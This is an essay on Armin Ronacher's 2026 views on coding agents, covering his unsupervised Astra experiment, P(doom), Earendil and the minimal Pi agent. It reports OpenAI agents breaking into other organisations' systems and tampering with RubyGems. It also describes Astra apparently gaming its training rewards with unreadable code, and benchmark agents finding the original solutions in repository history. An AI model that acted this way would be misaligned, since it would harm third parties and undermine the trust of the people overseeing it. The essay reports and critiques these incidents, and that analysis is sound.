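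### A minute to write, an hour to review

Ronacher's tone changed in early 2026 with *Agent Psychosis*. He described two months in 2025 when he barely slept, prompted Claude excessively and built many tools he hardly used. He now saw other people doing the same, cheering each other on in online groups where nobody looked at the code. His main example was Beads, a task tracker for agents by the programmer Steve Yegge. Beads had grown to 240,000 lines of code, and Ronacher considered the quality abysmal.

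His practical worry was code review in open-source projects. Anyone can propose a change, and a maintainer has to read it before accepting it. Writing a change used to take longer than reading it, which kept the number of proposals down. Ronacher now received changes that took "a minute to generate" and an hour to review. A careless change also looks much like a careful one until somebody has read it, and contributors were often hurt when their changes were refused because they thought they had helped. Ronacher admitted that he had sent such code to other people's projects himself.

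In February, Ronacher wrote in *The Final Bottleneck* that what he saw in some projects and companies was "deeply wrong and unsustainable". Agents had made it faster to write code, but a person still had to check it and take responsibility for it. In May he also complained, as quoted by Willison, that people had a model rewrite their bug reports, which added confident but usually wrong guesses about the cause. He wanted only the command they ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error.

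Review also keeps a team informed about its own program. In July, Ronacher argued in *The Tower Keeps Rising* that a programmer used to have to read a colleague's storage code and ask questions before changing it, and both learned something. An agent can make the change without that conversation. Each change may be sensible, and the program keeps working, so nobody notices that the team no longer understands it. Ronacher based this fear on his own experience of teams and some projects he had looked at, and he offered no measurements.

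He still saw value in AI, however. That same month, Codeberg, a German non-profit site for sharing code, banned projects written mostly by AI. Ronacher called the rule vague. He thought open-source developers could use language models to take power away from large companies.

### Two loops

On 23 June 2026, Ronacher published *The Coming Loop*, about people who no longer prompt their agents themselves. He distinguished two loops. The first is the agent's own: the model asks for a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model reports that it is done. The second belongs to the harness, which checks the finished work and can send the model back to continue. In simplified Python:

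```python
done = False
while not done:                       # the harness loop
    step = model(conversation)
    while step.tool_call:             # the agent's own loop
        conversation += [step, run(step.tool_call)]
        step = model(conversation)
    conversation += [step]
    done = check(conversation)
    if not done:
        conversation += ["Not finished. Continue."]
```

Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails five tests. In the inner loop, the model reads and edits the files, then reports success. `check` runs the tests and two still fail, so the outer loop starts the model again. Without the outer loop, a person would have looked at the work at this point. The check can be a test or another language model that evaluates the work. Some harnesses start a fresh conversation for each attempt or pass the task to another machine.

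Ronacher thought that harness loops already worked "astonishingly well" for some jobs. He had used one to translate MiniJinja from Rust to Go. A loop can also try ways to make a program faster and discard those that fail, or search code for security holes. These jobs either convert existing code or produce something nobody needs to keep.

Ronacher had little success with code that has to last. Models tend to handle an error where they find it. In the shop whose program crashed on a gift card with no address, a model would probably add a check for a missing address to every function that uses one. He prefers to rule out the bad state, for instance by making it impossible to create a parcel order without an address. A loop makes this worse because every round can add another check, and the program looks more robust as it becomes harder to understand.

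Even so, he doubted that anyone could opt out. Attackers and security researchers run loops against everybody's software, so maintainers will need machines to sort through the reports. Small teams with loops may also outbuild larger ones without them. He worried about what would happen to a program that only machines understand if its owners could no longer afford or access the best models. He wrote that he "presently" resented this future but had no doubt that it was coming.

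### Thirty-five hours with Astra

People had repeatedly told Ronacher to run a "software factory", in which agents organise and carry out a whole project. He tried it over a weekend when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Ronacher (2026) writes in *Astra for Coding* that he wanted a version of Python with virtual threads and lexical scoping. Virtual threads are tasks that take so little work to pause and resume that a program can run millions of them. Lexical scoping would confine a variable to the block of code that defines it. Both require deep changes to the interpreter, the program that runs Python code. He let the model choose its own way of working, keep notes in a folder and start further agents to help.

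He switched it off after 35 hours. It had used roughly 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and had delivered "absolutely nothing of value". Later in the post, Ronacher put the total at about 1 billion tokens, worth about $1,200 at OpenAI's list prices, without explaining the difference. The agents had exchanged around 1,400 messages, made 79 commits (saved sets of changes) and added 75,000 lines of code.

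The code got stranger as the weekend went on. The agents packed several statements into one line and referred to functions by bare numbers, so a reader had to look up what number 6 did. Their task names went from 1, 2 and 3 to "8b2c2b3". Ronacher suspected that OpenAI's training rewarded Astra for finishing long tasks and using few tokens, but penalized unreadable code only a little. He found that two of the cramped tests took 10% fewer tokens than the same tests laid out normally. This fits his theory, but he didn't know how OpenAI trained the model.

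Ronacher ran the project once, over one weekend, with a very ambitious goal and no supervision, and did not give the same job to another model. His experiment shows that an unsupervised model can work for 35 hours on a hard problem without getting anywhere, and what its code looks like when it does, but not how often this happens. In similar experiments, earlier models had usually stopped sooner and left something imperfect but readable. He also reported the same habits from Astra in his ordinary work, which is better evidence for his complaint about style than the factory is. He still called the model "absolutely impressive", and had used it to figure out how his robot vacuum cleaner works.

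### P(doom)

P(doom) is AI researchers' half-joking name for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, an AI company employee's estimate of more than 10% went viral. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Ronacher responded on 12 September with *P(doom)*. He shared most of Amodei's observations and many of his concerns, but felt "in strong opposition" to the post.

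Ronacher feared what AI does to people, and the damage to things that everyone shares. OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' computers and tampered with RubyGems, the public package index for the Ruby language. He also expected AI to make a lot of work more expensive. Software companies already had to pay AI companies to keep up with competitors and to deal with all the security holes that AI was finding, and he thought universities and other industries would be next. He did not expect AI to cause human extinction, even if nobody slowed down, and he did not worry about people using it to build nuclear weapons.

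Ronacher blamed much of this on the power of two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had trained their models on what the public had written, and the public now had to buy the benefits back. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to check the companies, but the one he proposed, METR, had close ties to both. Ronacher instead wanted to force companies to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He argued that this would bring "built-in pacing". The two companies could afford reckless experiments because they sold subscriptions at a loss and had money to spare, and he expected many of the problems to disappear if everyone had the same models on similar terms. He compared the result to mutually assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other has the same weapons.

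Amodei's main worry about slowing down was China. In the passage Ronacher quoted, Amodei argued that if America held back and China broke the agreement, China could come to dominate the world. He concluded that any deal had to be strictly verifiable, or too limited for a breach to matter militarily. Ronacher answered that the models causing trouble were American and closed. He was glad that Chinese companies trained open-weight models on the answers of American ones, because he thought this had saved Europe from complete dependence. He had been writing about this since June, when he published *Dangerous Technology For Americans Only*, on AI nationalism and European weakness.

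The trouble with Ronacher's proposal is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. He took some comfort from people's ability to turn off today's misbehaving systems once they find them, but that works because a company controls the servers. If a downloaded model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can neither switch off the copies nor repair them. Mutual deterrence doesn't help much either, because it depends on knowing whom to punish, and someone running a copy at home may be impossible to find. Closed models caused the recent incidents, but that is weak evidence for his proposal, because by his own account the two companies that make them were so far ahead that nobody else mattered.

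Ronacher's complaint about the concentration of power is harder to dismiss, and it marks a change in his views. In June 2025, he compared AI to the steam engine, which many manufacturers soon learned to build, and called optimism the more reasonable stance for everyone. Fifteen months later, the competition he had expected had not arrived among the strongest models.

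## Earendil, Pi and Lefos

Ronacher wrote these criticisms as the co-founder of an AI company. He met Colin Daymond Hanna, who came from San Francisco, in Vienna, where both now live. They founded Earendil in 2025 and incorporated it as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit US company that also names a public purpose. Earendil's charter commits it to making software and open protocols, strengthening human agency, bridging "division and ignorance", and cultivating "lasting joy and understanding". Ronacher announced the company in *Colin and Earendil* on 27 January 2026.

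### What the law requires

The announcement did not name the state of incorporation, but Delaware is a common choice for American start-ups and serves as an example. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit it has named. They must report to shareholders on their progress at least every two years, but need not publish the report.

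Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price when they sell control. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that this rule does not apply to public benefit corporations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). If Delaware law applies to Earendil's directors, they could therefore reject a higher bid from a company that planned to close the code of Pi, Earendil's free coding agent, and accept a lower one.

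The directors could also choose the higher one. Pi's users could not sue, because directors owe no duty to the people who are meant to benefit. In a private company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% can sue over how the directors balanced the competing interests. Those shareholders would probably lose if the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that some sensible person might approve. Since 2020, shareholders have been able to give up public benefit status without a special majority.

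Earendil has not published its revenue or the amount it has raised. *I've sold out* (Zechner, 2026) mentions early-stage investors without naming them. Mario Zechner, the Austrian programmer who created Pi, invested a small amount before joining as the team's seventh member in April 2026.

### Lefos

Lefos is an AI agent that people reach by email or through the messaging app Telegram. Users can bring colleagues into the conversation, schedule recurring tasks, and have Lefos translate messages or edit drafts, according to *Earendil*, a company profile on the website of the conference organiser AI Engineer. If a user grants it access to Google Workspace, Lefos can also create documents and send calendar invitations.

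Ronacher and Hanna had each built a version of an earlier email agent, Elwing. Zechner tested both versions. Hanna's behaved erratically during one long conversation, after which they called it the "demented elf".

Ronacher argued for Lefos in *Mario and Earendil* (2026). He wrote that AI systems could do a lot of damage, some of it as "low-grade degradation everywhere at once", such as the insincere emails in his inbox. If an assistant only helps people write faster, everyone receives more messages that nobody thought about. He wanted "more thought rather than more throughput", and described Lefos as deliberate by design and meant to help people communicate with care.

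### Four tools

Lefos runs on Pi, which Zechner started because he was unhappy with Claude Code. He had liked it when it was simple, but wrote in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025) that it had become a "spaceship" by late 2025 and that he had no use for 80% of its functions. Its instructions to the model also changed with every release, which disrupted his work. He wanted to control everything in the context, the text that the model reads before each reply.

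Pi gives the model four tools by default. `read` opens a file, `write` creates or replaces one, `edit` changes part of one, and `bash` runs a command in the terminal. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation, is about twenty lines long. Together with the tool descriptions, it is under 1,000 tokens. Zechner argued that the best models had learned in training what a coding agent does, so they did not need 10,000 tokens of explanation.

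Suppose a program prints the city on a parcel label in capitals, and a test fails because a customer typed a space before "Graz". The programmer starts Pi in the project's folder and asks it to fix the test. Pi sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the request and any project instructions from a file named `AGENTS.md`. The model might then make four tool calls, one after another:

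```
bash  pytest test_labels.py
read  labels.py
edit  labels.py
bash  pytest test_labels.py
```

The first call runs the test and returns the error, and the second returns the code. For the third, the model supplies the text it wants to replace and the new text:

```json
{
  "path": "labels.py",
  "oldText": "order.address.city.upper()",
  "newText": "order.address.city.strip().upper()"
}
```

The added `strip()` removes the space. Pi makes the change only if the old text matches the file exactly, which stops the model from editing a line it has reproduced incorrectly. The last call shows that the test passes. The model then writes a short summary without calling a tool, and Pi stops. The model processes the conversation so far at every step, so a long system prompt adds to the cost each time.

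Zechner left out many features of other agents, including to-do lists, a planning mode and sub-agents (further agents that take on part of a task). Users who want them can install an extension or ask Pi to write one. Pi comes with documentation that the model can read to write the extension, and Pi can load it without restarting. Ronacher (2026) said in *Pi* that his agent had written all his extensions to his specifications. One of them, `/answer`, collects the questions in the model's last reply and puts them into a form. Another, `/review`, starts a separate branch of the conversation to check the code and then brings the findings back.

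This is close to the approach Ronacher took with Flask, and it likewise expects users to know what they want to add.

### Running without asking

Pi changes files and runs commands without first getting the user's approval. Zechner's reason is that a useful coding agent has to read files, run code and use the network, which is all an attacker needs to steal data through hidden instructions. Cutting off the network would prevent this but make the agent mostly useless, and attackers can get around a list of approved sites. He therefore called the checks in other agents "mostly security theater", and said everyone turned them off anyway to get work done. He told people who were uncomfortable with this to run Pi in a container, such as one made with Docker, or to use another agent.

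This argument works better for attackers than for accidents. If a model is about to delete the wrong folder, a prompt gives the user a chance to notice. People who approve hundreds of commands a day may stop reading them, but that is a reason to ask only about the dangerous ones. Pi's home page, Earendil's *Pi Coding Agent*, now links to example extensions that ask for permission, protect chosen files or confine the agent, but a beginner gets none of this protection by default.

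### OpenClaw and the move to Earendil

In January 2026, Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw went viral. It is an agent that takes requests through a chat app and writes and runs code to carry them out. Few people knew that Steinberger had built it from Pi's components until Ronacher wrote about it on 31 January. For the next two months Zechner had three to five calls a day, many of them with investors and large companies that wanted to fund Pi or hire him.

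Zechner did not want to run a start-up, and he had a bad memory of selling one. He had worked at RoboVM, a company whose open-source software brought Java programs to the iPhone. Xamarin bought the company and closed the code. Microsoft then bought Xamarin and shut RoboVM down. Zechner had to write the post telling users that the software was no longer open source. Volunteers copied the last open version, had games working on it within days, and still maintain their copy.

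Ronacher and Hanna made Zechner an offer in February, and he announced on 8 April that he was joining Earendil and bringing Pi with him. The company now owns Pi and its trademark. Zechner leads the project, and the three decide together what goes into it and which parts are open source.

Pi's core has the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the code, and Zechner promised that the licence would never change. He also announced paid additions. Some would be Fair Source, like Sentry's later software, and become open source after a delay. Others, including cloud services and features for large companies, would be proprietary.

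Zechner expected users to be suspicious and asked them to hear him out before they got out "the pitchforks". He agreed with the cynics that company charters are worth nothing, and asked users to rely on Ronacher's record and on their right to copy the code. That right is the only firm guarantee, because nobody can withdraw the MIT licence from a version that is already public. But the licence would also allow Earendil to build a closed version later. As RoboVM showed, users can then continue from the last open version if enough of them are willing to do the work.

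### Closed on arrival

Pi's popularity brought a flood of bug reports and code changes, many of them machine-written. The project automatically closes everything new contributors submit. A maintainer may later reopen a submission or approve the contributor for future contributions.

In *Building Pi With Pi* (2026), Ronacher wrote that people outside Earendil submitted 3,145 reports and changes over 90 days. The system closed 2,504 of them because the contributors did not have approval. The maintainers reopened 17% of those, and the share rises to 26% if it includes reports that stayed closed but led to a fix. They eventually merged 60 of the 714 closed code changes, about 8%. The figures don't show how much of what the maintainers didn't accept was machine-written, or whether they missed something good.

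The maintainers use Pi to investigate the reports. The `/is` command tells the agent to read a report and find the cause in the code, and explicitly tells it not to trust any analysis in the report. This only partly works, because the guesses in machine-written reports still mislead the model. Several copies of Pi can investigate different reports at once, and a person then reviews the results one by one. Ronacher contrasted this with OpenClaw, where he said agents already did the development without supervision.

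### The Databricks comparison

The best outside evidence for Pi's small design comes from Databricks, which sells data and AI software. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues tested agents on their company's own code. *Databricks' Internal Coding Benchmark* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the results to 8 July 2026.

The team selected recent changes by Databricks engineers that had good tests. For each one, they described the goal without giving away the solution, removed the tests and let an agent write the change. When the agent reported that it had finished, they put the tests back and counted the task as solved if the code passed. They did not use a language model as a judge, because they had found that this rewards answers that only sound right. In early runs, agents could find the original solution in the project's history, so the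 team blocked access to that history.

They then ran the same models at the same effort level in Pi and in the model makers' own harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Quality was the same, but the cost per task differed, sometimes by more than a factor of two. Pi sent about a third as much context per turn and finished in fewer runs.

The number of tokens a model uses can matter more than the price of each token. Anthropic's larger Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet cost $2.09 per task and solved 81%, while Opus cost $1.94 and solved 87%.

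Earendil's *Pi, Minimal and Performant* (2026) goes further and says that Pi with Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate. Gaba and colleagues warn that differences of a couple of points can disappear in real work, so the lower cost is the safer conclusion. The evidence also comes from one company's code. Databricks has built its own tool for switching between models and harnesses, so it has an interest in showing that switching is worthwhile.

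### Pi 1.0 and Pi Durable

Version 1.0 of Pi came out on 1 October 2026. Earendil's *Pi 1.0* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of people use Pi every week. The biggest change concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Zechner had written in 2025 that Pi "does not and will not support MCP". He objected that one popular set of browser tools added 13,700 tokens of descriptions to every conversation, even if the model never used the tools.

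Pi 1.0 supports MCP through a feature called Codemode. The model writes JavaScript that calls the tools from a sandbox, a closed-off environment (Foroudian, 2026, *Pi 1.0*). A script could fetch a hundred bug reports and return only the ten that mention a crash, so the model would not have to read the rest. Pi can also load a tool only when the model needs it, which addresses much of Zechner's objection.

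On the same day the company released Pi Durable, an experimental package for building long-running agents. Ordinary Pi works in a terminal for one person, who can tell it to continue after a crash. An agent that answers a whole team's messages has to recover by itself. Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026) explains that the package saves a checkpoint after each step. If the computer fails, a new process opens the same storage and continues from there. It resends an interrupted model request, but repeats an interrupted tool call only if that is safe, which is true of running a test but not of paying an invoice. Otherwise, it tells the model that the call was interrupted.

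Both use the MIT licence. By 21 October, Pi had reached version 1.3.0, which Brethof AI's *Pi Coding Agent review* recommended. The review noted that Pi still acts without asking, though it shows every action on screen, and criticised it for reporting each installation and update to Pi's website unless the user turns this off.

### Selling agents, warning about agents

Less than four weeks before Pi 1.0, Ronacher wrote that AI engineering increasingly reminded him of *neijuan*, a Chinese term for a system that demands more and more effort and competition without better results. In March, Zechner had complained, in a passage that Willison quoted, that programmers had "given up all discipline and agency for a sort of addiction". Both men make software that other people can use in this way. Ronacher described unattended loops with mixed feelings in *The Coming Loop*. Some of them run on Pi,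 which he called "cool to see". Some of the spam in Pi's tracker came from copies of OpenClaw, which is built on Pi.

Ronacher blames that spam on the people who run the agents. He dislikes even the word "agent" because he thinks only humans have agency. His view is partly reasonable, but Earendil, which promises to strengthen human agency, also chooses Pi's defaults, and by default Pi acts without asking anyone.

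He also argues more broadly that refusing to build AI tools would not stop the change. He already assumed that AI could be useful, and thought the open question was what kind of software people would make with it. Earendil would try to "nudge" the change in a better direction. With Pi, it can do this mainly by example. The maintainers review what their agents write and reject careless contributions, but the MIT licence gives them no control over how others use the code. Earendil has far more control over Lefos, but has not published any evidence that Lefos users write more thoughtfully or send fewer emails.
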